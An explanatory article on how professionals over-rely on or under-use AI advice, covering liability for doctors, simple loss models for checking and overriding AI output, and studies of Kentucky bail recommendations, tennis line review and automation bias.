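# Over-reliance on AI tools and under-use of them by workers who answer for the results

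## Two opposite errors and one person who answers for both

Over-reliance and under-reliance are opposite errors in using advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A worker over-relies by accepting a wrong output, and under-relies by rejecting or not using a correct one that would have improved the result. Researchers first studied these errors in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where people supervised automatic controls. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and office staff now face the same problem, as their employers ask them both to use AI tools and to check the output. When an error gets through, the worker who signed off the result usually answers for it.

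A hospital doctor might read chest scans with a diagnostic aid, a program that marks each scan as suspicious or clear. The doctor looks at the scan and the mark, then either accepts the mark or overrides it by reporting something different. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor accepts the mark | Doctor overrides the mark |
|---|---|---|
| **The mark is right** | Correct report | Under-reliance: the doctor discards a right answer |
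| **The mark is wrong** | Over-reliance: the doctor passes on the program's error | Correct report: the doctor catches the error |

Both errors can end in the same harm. Suppose a patient has an early tumour. The program may mark the scan as clear and the doctor may agree, or the program may mark it as suspicious and the doctor may take the shadow for an old scar. Either way, the patient goes home untreated and can ask why the doctor trusted the program or ignored it. In the Texas McCombs interview *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Shefali Patil, an organisational psychologist at the University of Texas, said that doctors who err without the AI will have to explain why they did not take its recommendation. She said doctors who follow a mistaken recommendation carry the responsibility because the machine is not a human being.

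The two complaints differ in how established they are in law. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts regard an assistive AI as a tool and the professional as responsible for the final decision. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation can therefore face a malpractice suit, much like one who misreads a test. The argument for liability when a doctor fails to use AI is still emerging. It depends on certain tools becoming part of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful professional in the same situation. Experiments with mock jurors have begun to measure how much people blame a doctor for each choice.

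### Counting both errors

Reliance is something a person does, whatever they feel about the tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole. Its definition of over-reliance is slightly wider than the one above because it includes giving a system a task it should not have. The paper also treats avoiding a system altogether as under-reliance. That case deserves its own name, under-adoption, which means not using an AI tool at all for work in which it would help. If a doctor never opens the diagnostic aid, there is no mark for the doctor to reject or for a later reviewer to compare with the report.

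Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and pointed out that someone can score well by always following a highly accurate system, without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may transfer poorly to professionals.

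An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the diagnostic aid is right on 90 of 100 scans, and each scan has only two possible readings, so overriding a wrong mark always gives the right reading.

| How the doctor uses the aid | Wrong marks accepted (of 10) | Right marks overridden (of 90) | Scans reported correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every mark | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides ten marks at random | 9 | 9 | 82 |
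| Overrides at the slightest doubt | 1 | 21 | 78 |
| Overrides ten marks, mostly the wrong ones | 2 | 2 | 96 |

If a hospital investigated only the cases in which a doctor followed bad advice, the third doctor would have the best record of the four, with one such case, despite making the most mistakes overall. If it investigated only ignored warnings, it would find no fault with the first doctor, who caught none of the aid's errors. Counting how often doctors agree with the aid does not help either, because the second and fourth doctors both agree with it 90 times, yet one makes 18 mistakes and the other makes four.

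The last column is the aid's own 90 correct marks, plus the wrong marks that the doctor corrects, minus the right marks that the doctor spoils. For the third doctor this gives 90 + 9 − 21 = 78. A doctor improves on the aid only by correcting more marks than he or she spoils.

In real experiments people often fail that test. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, summarised in Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors. Where people alone outperformed the AI, pairing the two improved results. Where the AI alone was better, adding a person to check its work made performance worse than the AI's alone. In a task like the scan reading, that can happen only if people spoil more right outputs than they correct wrong ones. Under-reliance can therefore worsen results when the tool is better than its user, even if it looks prudent. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026),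 in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, draw a more general point from the same meta-analysis, that adding AI usually improves on what people manage alone, but the pair often does worse than the stronger of the two.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Researchers paired these two errors before modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the engineering company Honeywell, described four ways people deal with automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do.

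Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and false alarms to neglect of base rates, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm always catches it but also sounds wrongly in 2 per cent of the other checks, operators will hear about 20 false alarms for every true one. An operator who stops responding is right that most of the alarms are false, but will still miss the fault. Parasuraman and Riley also held that *abuse* can promote both misuse and disuse, so part of the cause of a worker's error can lie in decisions other people made long before the worker used the tool.

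Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), added an account of why people rely on machines too much or too little. They began with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also described some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator who trusts the automation may have no time to use it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

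They call a good match between trust and the automation's real capability *calibration*. Overtrust exceeds the capability and distrust falls short of it. Calibration on average is not enough. Trust also needs *resolution*, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how closely it follows a particular function or moment. The doctor who overrides ten marks at random has, in a sense, the correct overall opinion of an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, but that opinion does not vary from scan to scan, so it doesn't help the doctor find the ten errors. Advice to "trust the tool the right amount" does not address the harder problem of knowing when to trust it.

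### How far the position is a double bind

Press accounts often present the worker's position as hopeless. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), for instance, describes a "no-win" scenario for doctors. The stronger term is *double bind*. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and three colleagues introduced it in a 1956 paper on the causes of schizophrenia, which Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, reprinted. Their theory concerned families, and their conditions were fairly strict:

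- Two or more people take part, one of them the "victim", and the experience recurs.
- The victim receives a command backed by punishment.
- A second command, also backed by punishment, conflicts with the first at a more abstract level, often through tone or gesture.
- A further prohibition, or something that works like one, keeps the victim from leaving.

"Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" says that the victim of a double bind cannot comment on the contradictory demands. It gives the example of a Zen master who holds a stick over a pupil's head and threatens to strike if the pupil calls the stick real, calls it unreal, or says nothing.

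Some of this fits the doctor well, because the situation recurs with every scan and either error can bring a penalty. Bateson and colleagues also allowed for conflicting commands from two people. This fits a workplace where a manager presses staff to use the tool while a court expects independent judgement. Some employers add to the manager's pressure by setting targets for AI use.

The contradiction fits less well. "Accept the right outputs" and "override the wrong ones" are compatible commands, and a doctor who could always tell the outputs apart would obey both. The Zen pupil has no such option. The doctor's two commands conflict because it takes time and effort to find out whether an output is right. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the schedule allows three, the doctor has to guess which command applies, and will sometimes break one of them. The conflict is therefore a matter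 of degree, and an employer can alter it by changing the schedule or the tool.

Whether the worker can leave or object also varies. Patil notes in the Texas McCombs interview that doctors have no control over the systems their hospital buys. Some could still leave the program closed, complain to a committee or find another job. Even the Zen pupil, in Bateson's telling, might reach up and take the stick away, and the master might accept that response. A worker who tells a manager that nobody could check so many outputs, and gets a lighter load, has done much the same. For work with AI, it is therefore more useful to define a double bind loosely, as a position in which a person faces conflicting demands, risks a penalty for failing either, and cannot easily leave or object. Many workers with AI tools meet the first two conditions, but whether they meet the third depends on the employer.

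### The superhuman dilemma

Patil developed the medical version of the argument with Christopher Myers, a management scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins Medicine. Their opinion article, "Calibrating AI Reliance – A Physician's Superhuman Dilemma", appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, the article argues that health care organisations are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. These organisations expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors, but leave each doctor to decide when to defer to it and when to override it. Because the systems do not reveal how they reach a recommendation, doctors know that the output is sometimes wrong but not when or why. In research the article cites, people consistently see doctors as the most liable party after a bad outcome, ahead of hospitals, vendors and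 regulators. The three co-authors call the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

"Superhuman" refers to a habit of crediting doctors with extraordinary mental, physical and moral abilities and then judging them by that standard. The three writers expect this habit to cause burnout and constant second-guessing, which would lead to more of the errors that AI was supposed to prevent. They want hospitals to take over part of calibrating reliance on AI, for example by tracking where its advice succeeds and training doctors in simulations.

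In the article, "false positive" means relying on wrong AI guidance, and "false negative" means under-relying on accurate guidance. In medicine the same terms usually describe the diagnosis, and Patil uses them that way in the interview. A doctor who misses a disease by accepting the AI's mistaken "clear" mark has made a false positive in the article's sense but a false negative in the usual medical sense.

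One objection is that doctors have always worked with fallible tests and colleagues, and that the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. This objection is strongest when a tool's error rates are known and stable. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that reliance on an opaque system may be harder to evaluate than reliance on a validated scale. The malpractice lawyer Mark McNabola also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that understaffing and profit pressure often leave clinicians too little time to check AI suggestions carefully. The prediction about burnout and errors has weaker support. The article identifies a plausible danger but does not measure its size, and Patil says that the finding about second-guessing comes from research on organisations in general, which the three are extrapolating to doctors.

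### Accountability, liability and control

Much of the dispute depends on three ideas that people commonly group under the word "responsibility". Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. Liability means that a court can make a person or organisation pay for a harm. Control is the practical power to choose the tool, understand or change how it works, and set aside enough time to check it.

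A worker can have accountability, legal liability or control without having the other two. A doctor who overrides an AI tool and harms nobody may still have to justify the decision to a head of department, although no patient has a claim. A hospital can be liable alongside the doctor it employs, so the doctor who answers for an error is not always the only one who pays. In either case, the doctor may have little control over the tool. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients insisted that a physician must stand behind every decision. The physicians agreed that they remained responsible, but pointed out that they did not control how the systems were designed or how they worked.

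Workers can lose further control over a result while remaining formally responsible for it. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that clinicians end up as the last line of defence against medical AI's mistakes, whether regulators or individual hospitals oversee it. Hospitals that lack the staff to test a system locally also turn to these clinicians to do the testing.

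Uncertainty about liability adds to the strain. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable, as "the clinician of record", for following a harmful recommendation, but was unsure whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. The trainee family doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, had fewer doubts and agreed that "The LLM said so", referring to a large language model such as a chatbot, does not justify a clinical decision. They also found the model's support a relief, but several thought this feeling was misleading because their responsibility had not changed. One trainee would consider sharing that responsibility only if a manufacturer vouched for a 99 per cent chance of being correct and accepted legal responsibility.

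## How the cost of each error shapes the choice to accept, check or override

A worker who answers for a result but has little time to examine it must decide whether checking each output is worth the effort. A simple model of losses shows how blame, time and the tool's accuracy affect that decision. The model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Its units could be minutes, money or anything else the worker would rather not lose.

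### When checking pays

A check benefits the worker only if the AI is wrong, the check finds the error, and someone would otherwise have blamed the worker for it. Checking therefore pays when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (blame for a missed error) > checking cost

where the checking cost is the time and effort a worker needs to find out whether an output is right.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a check finds 60 per cent of its errors. A missed error brings the worker blame of 100, and a check takes effort of 2 on the same scale. On average the check spares the worker 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 in blame, so it is worth doing. If the AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same check spares the worker 0.6 and is no longer worth the effort. An employer who loses 1,000 on each missed error would still want the check, because it saves the employer 6 on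 average.

Checking is worthwhile for the worker when the tool's error rate is above about 3.3 per cent, and for the employer when it is above about 0.33 per cent. Between those two rates, the employer wants checks that leave the worker worse off. A more accurate tool can then lead to more errors in the finished work. With a 5 per cent error rate, the worker checks, and two errors in every 100 outputs get through. If an upgrade cuts the rate to 3 per cent, the worker stops checking and three get through.

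An instruction to check does not change this calculation unless someone notices when a worker skips the check. At the 1 per cent error rate, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 15 for skipping it would add 1.5 to the 0.6, just enough to make checking worthwhile.

### One task, three ways of doing it

The worker may also be able to do the task without AI. Suppose that working by hand takes extra time worth 4 and leads to an error 3 per cent of the time, with blame of 50 for each error. The total cost is then 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. At the 5 per cent error rate, using the AI unchecked costs 5 in expected blame. The worker therefore uses the AI and checks its output, which costs 4 (2 for the check and 2 for the errors it misses).

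The table adds one pressure at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

| Situation | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, checked | Cheapest for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | AI, checked |
| Colleagues or managers trust AI users less (2 for using AI) | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | By hand |
| The employer penalises staff who do not use AI (3 for working by hand) | 8.5 | 7 | 6 | AI, checked |
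| A deadline raises the checking cost from 2 to 4 | 8.5 | 7 | 8 | AI, unchecked |

Neither the tool's accuracy nor the worker's changes across the four rows. In the last row, the option that costs the worker least costs the employer the most. If each error costs the employer 1,000 and time costs the employer the same as it costs the worker, unchecked use costs the employer 50 per task, compared with 34 for work by hand and 24 for checked use.

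The effect of a deadline depends on the other pressures on the worker. If the deadline were the only pressure, accepting output unchecked would carry the lowest loss, at 5 compared with 5.5 for working by hand. If the worker also faced the trust penalty, but no penalty for avoiding AI, working by hand would carry the lowest loss. The same deadline could therefore lead workers in one office to accept output unread and workers in another to stop using the tool.

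The second row depends on the assumption that people forgive a worker's own mistake more readily than one that came from a machine. If both kinds of mistake brought blame of 100, the loss from working by hand would be 7, and the trust penalty would not be enough to make the worker give up the AI.

### When to override

After a check the worker may still be unsure. The doctor reading chest scans in the earlier example may see a shadow that the diagnostic aid has marked as clear and be unable to tell what it is. The doctor then has to weigh the blame for following wrong advice, A, against the blame for overriding right advice, B. The doctor believes the aid is wrong with probability q.

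Following the aid has an expected cost of q × A. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × B. Overriding is cheaper when q × A is greater than (1 − q) × B, which rearranges to

q > B / (A + B)

How much evidence the doctor needs to override the aid also depends on the aid's record. If the aid is wrong on 10 scans in 100, the odds that it is right are nine to one before the doctor looks at the scan. The doctor needs evidence strong enough to outweigh those odds.

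| Blame | Override when the believed chance that the AI is wrong exceeds | What the doctor sees must be this many times likelier if the aid is wrong than if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (A = B) | 50% | 9 |
| Overriding right advice is three times worse (B = 3A) | 75% | 27 |
| Following wrong advice is three times worse (A = 3B) | 25% | 3 |

Suppose a doctor would be blamed three times as much for overriding the aid when it is right as for accepting it when it is wrong. A doctor who thinks the aid is 70 per cent likely to be wrong still expects less blame for agreeing with it. If the ratio is reversed, the doctor expects less blame for overriding the aid, even when it seems 70 per cent likely to be right. A doctor who minimises blame will switch from accepting to overriding at the point that is best for the patient only if the two kinds of blame are in the same ratio as the two kinds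 of harm.

Doubling both A and B makes checking more worthwhile but doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on their ratio. A hospital that punishes both errors more severely may therefore get its staff to check more, but it will not correct a bias towards agreeing or disagreeing.

### Why people may follow advice too much

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) studied what happens when advice changes how bad a mistake is. In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action, like a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and the algorithm uses data the judge has never seen.

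Detaining a defendant needlessly costs c₁, and releasing one when the outcome turns out badly costs c₂. A judge who wants to minimize the expected cost releases the defendant when the chance of a bad outcome is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), which is the same formula as the override threshold with different labels.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a surcharge that applies only to mistakes made against the recommendation. If the algorithm recommends jail, the threshold for release falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + surcharge). Suppose a needless jailing has a cost of 1 and a bad release a cost of 3, so that the judge normally releases anyone with a risk of up to 25 per cent. A surcharge of 4 lowers that limit to 12.5 per cent. A judge who still puts the risk at 20 per cent after considering the recommendation will now jail a defendant they would otherwise have released.

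A recommendation gives this judge information, but it also adds an extra penalty for mistakes made by going against it. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences *recommendation-dependent*, and prove that increasing the extra penalty never reduces agreement with the advice and never improves results for the organisation. If the penalty is very large, the judge departs from the advice only when certain, and anything that only the judge knew goes unused. Giving advice can then be worse than giving none, for example when the judge knows much more than the algorithm. The distortion tends to be greater in hard cases, where the judge may well be wrong with either decision.

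They suggest two reasons why people treat mistakes made against advice as worse. One is institutional, because a bad outcome attracts more scrutiny when someone went against advice. That scrutiny is often stricter for some errors than for others. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, and losses count double, they will choose as though every mistake made against the advice were twice as bad as the same mistake made following it.

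McLaughlin and Spiess predict too much agreement with advice because their model adds a penalty for departing from it. If an employer or a court instead penalised people more for following bad advice, the same model would predict too many overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the judge and the organisation agree on how bad each mistake is. Where the two disagree, pressure to follow the advice may improve decisions from the organisation's point of view.

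One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation in borderline cases. If withholding it adds no extra penalty, some version of this system always does at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky provided an unusual test of this idea because its judges already had access to risk ratings when they began to receive recommendations based on those ratings. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case. The judge decides within a few minutes whether to require money bail, which can keep a defendant who cannot pay in jail until trial.

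From March 2011 the officers used a checklist of 12 questions, on matters such as pending cases and missed court dates, to score each defendant from 0 to 24. Scores up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk and scores of 14 or more as high. The judges heard the risk level but not the score. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring did not change. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the law, 90 per cent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, yet judges released only 32 per cent of those defendants without money bail.

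Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 of these cases to compare two explanations of how advice affects judges. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions, because they already had the risk level. If a recommendation also makes some mistakes have less serious consequences for the judge, releases should have risen at low and moderate risk and stayed the same at high risk.

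Releases without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low and moderate groups relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half from a base of 31 per cent. This figure probably overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional.

To separate the two changes, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because the risk label changed at that line and defendants just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is a first estimate of what the recommendation added.

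Albright then estimated that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. This estimate came from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16 per cent, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

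A simpler comparison supports this. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero, so the judge learned nothing new from the label "low risk". The share of them released still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Reduced blame fits these results because the public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Albright told McKay that once the law recommended release, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Overriding the recommendation also took little effort, since a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

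Kentucky's law lowered A, the blame for following advice that turns out wrong, while McLaughlin and Spiess's surcharge raises B, the blame for overriding advice that was right. Both make people follow advice more. If A and B start at 100 each, halving A or doubling B raises the override threshold from 50 to 67 per cent. Albright also gives an example of the surcharge: Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

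The study is strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform, but weaker evidence about blame, because Albright observed the judges' decisions and not their reasons. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they took it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The extra releases also may not reflect over-reliance, since the legislature wanted more releases and Albright did not test whether these were mistakes.

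### Deciding whether to consult the AI at all

Unlike the judges in Kentucky, who received the recommendation whether they wanted it or not, a doctor can often choose whether to open the tool, and any recommendation it gives can later become evidence. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models this choice for a doctor deciding between a standard treatment and a non-standard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug.

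The table gives two sets of liability rules. Under the prevailing rules, giving the standard treatment always protects the doctor from liability. Under the emerging rules, the AI's recommendation replaces the usual standard of care.

| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable for harm under prevailing rules? | Liable for harm under emerging rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
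| Standard | Non-standard | Yes, and a suit is more likely than without AI | Yes |
| Non-standard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | Yes, but a suit is less likely than without AI | No |

Under the prevailing rules, a doctor may be nearly sure that a patient needs the non-standard treatment and intend to prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. Consulting the AI earns a fee but also creates a record. If the patient comes to harm, it will be because the standard treatment was right. An accurate AI will probably have recommended that treatment, so the patient's lawyer can point to the advice the doctor ignored.

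Dai and Singh's formula for the added liability is

(chance that the standard treatment is right) × (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × (extra liability for ignoring the AI)

The middle term allows for the chance that the AI wrongly agreed with the doctor, which would help the defence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fee is worth 1 to the doctor after costs and the extra liability is 20. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the doctor gains by consulting it only if the standard treatment has less than an 8.3 per cent chance of being right. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 6.3 per cent. Greater accuracy therefore discourages this doctor from consulting the AI in some cases, because disagreement from a more accurate AI would be more damaging in court.

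The doctor in this example consults the AI when nearly certain, avoids it when somewhat less certain, and consults it again when very uncertain, because the doctor then means to follow it. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns*, Dai says more simply that doctors overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment". That describes part of the model but leaves out the very uncertain doctor who wants help.

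In Dai and Singh's model, a doctor who cared only about the patient would instead consult the AI only when the right treatment is in real doubt, and would always follow its recommendations. Dai and Singh call it *overuse* when a doctor consults the AI for patients whose right treatment is clear. This differs from over-reliance because the doctor may ignore the output. Their *underuse* is close to under-adoption.

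Moving to the emerging rules does not solve the problem. Dai and Singh found that the move reduces underuse for some patients but increases it for others, and that the same is true of overuse.

The argument is theoretical, with no data on what doctors do. It also assumes that a court can see what the AI recommended, and that a doctor faces no penalty for never opening the tool. If courts began to treat failure to use AI as negligence, doctors would have less reason to avoid the tool.

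### Tennis officials under electronic review

Professional tennis gives a cleaner measure of how people respond to the consequences of each error, because cameras record where the ball landed. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, confirm or overturn it on a screen in front of the crowd. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading, so they had no advice to follow, but they knew it might correct them.

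If an official wrongly called a ball "in", a successful challenge usually settled the point. But a wrong "out" call stopped play, so after it was reversed, the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players could dispute that decision too.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, a paper they revised in November 2026, compared 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. With review, officials called more of the close balls in:

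- For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher, compared with about 25 per cent without review.
- For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower.

Officials thus made more of the mistakes that were easy to put right and fewer of those that were awkward to reverse. The trouble a reversal caused seems to have mattered more to them than how likely it was. Among calls within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls but only 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who wanted as few public reversals as possible had reason to call more close balls "out".

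Behaviour within matches is consistent with this. After a call was publicly overturned, officials leaned away from that mistake in their next close calls, and did so more after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call.

Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that people take less care when they expect a machine to catch their errors, a common worry about such systems. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. On the closest serves, however, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32 per cent.

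Tournaments did not adopt review at random, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also measured how far the change in mistakes on balls landing within 20 mm outside the line exceeded the average change on balls landing within 40 mm inside it. The gap was 14.5 points across all the matches. It shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at events they could observe both with and without review. They cannot tell whether officials were responding to a machine in particular or would have done the same under human review. A leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

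An employer who counts only total errors can miss a change in the kind of error. In the raw data for calls within 100 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 per 100, while mistaken "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. That is an improvement if both mistakes matter equally. If a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a mistaken "out" call, the change in the officials' behaviour would reduce the value of the system. A hospital that added automatic review of its doctors' reports could face the same problem if doctors began to avoid whichever error was more embarrassing to have reversed.

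### What the cost model leaves out

The simple model assumes the worker cares only about time and blame. Most doctors also care about their patients, and most lawyers about their clients. Dai and Singh include this concern by weighting the doctor's own interests against the patient's. In the simple model, it acts like extra blame. At the 1 per cent error rate, a check was not worth the worker's time, but if the worker also minds the harm to the client, at 300 per error, the check is worth 2.4 and becomes worthwhile again. An employer whose staff check more than their incentives justify may be benefiting from this concern.

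Professional pride can make workers check more, but it can also make them override good advice. A radiologist who takes pride in careful work may find it intolerable to sign an unread report. Another who takes pride in independent judgement may dislike agreeing with a machine, and may override it even when it is right.

The model also assumes that workers know the numbers. But a worker may have only a rough idea of how often the tool is wrong, and may learn little from experience if most errors surface months later or never. Blame is just as uncertain, and a small chance of losing a licence may weigh more on someone than the expected loss suggests. Blame can also depend on what the worker did beforehand. A doctor with a record of a careful check may be blamed less if an error slips through, which would make checking worthwhile even when it finds nothing.

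Finally, the model includes the chance that a check catches an error, but not the chance that a hurried or anxious check leads the worker to change a correct output.

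## Why errors pass human checks, and what accountability changes

A worker can decide that a check is worth the effort and still miss the error. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person follows the aid's wrong advice although better evidence is available, as when a doctor reports a tumour because the diagnostic aid marked a harmless scar as suspicious. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not point it out.

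Checking is hard, so some errors would get through no matter who had done the work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors, all from the managers' own field. Managers who thought an AI tool had drafted the documents caught about 41 per cent of the errors, and those who thought one of their employees had drafted them did no better.

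### Rare errors and fluent answers

A person checking a reliable tool has few errors to find. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay about operators of automated industrial plants, cites evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

Rare errors also make it hard for workers to learn how often the tool is wrong. Suppose, as in the cost model above, that a tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a check finds 60 per cent of its errors. Each check has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding an error. After 50 checks, about three workers in four will have found nothing, and may reasonably conclude that the next check is a waste of time. Their estimate of the chance of error in the checking formula has dropped towards zero, although the tool has not improved.

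A worker who checks a language model's answer may see no sign that it is wrong, because a chatbot usually writes its mistakes in the same confident prose as everything else. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to such answers, using seven short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

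Some participants could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In their first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and about 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

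Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every answer and found no significant difference between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. The wrong answers evidently did little to make people more cautious. Since nobody in these experiments saw a clumsily written answer, the results don't show how much of this was due to fluency.

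Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the result. Surrender was more likely among people who trusted AI more and less likely among those who scored higher on a short intelligence test.

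"Surrender" is a stronger word than the data support. Shaw and Nave applied it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, even though some of these people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Someone who can solve fewer than half of the puzzles alone also has good reason to rely on a source they expect to do better, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. They do show clearly that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, and that most people who consulted it did not notice when it was wrong.

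### When the AI answers first

An answer already on the screen can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. It can also affect whether people think they know enough to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

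In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. In the last experiment, people declined 35 per cent without AI and 1 per cent when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In another experiment, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

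Difficult cases at work often reach a specialist because someone admits they don't know the answer. If an AI answer makes workers less willing to admit that, the case may never get a second check. But doctors and lawyers may be slower to guess in their work than people are about film trivia, because they have a professional duty to be right.

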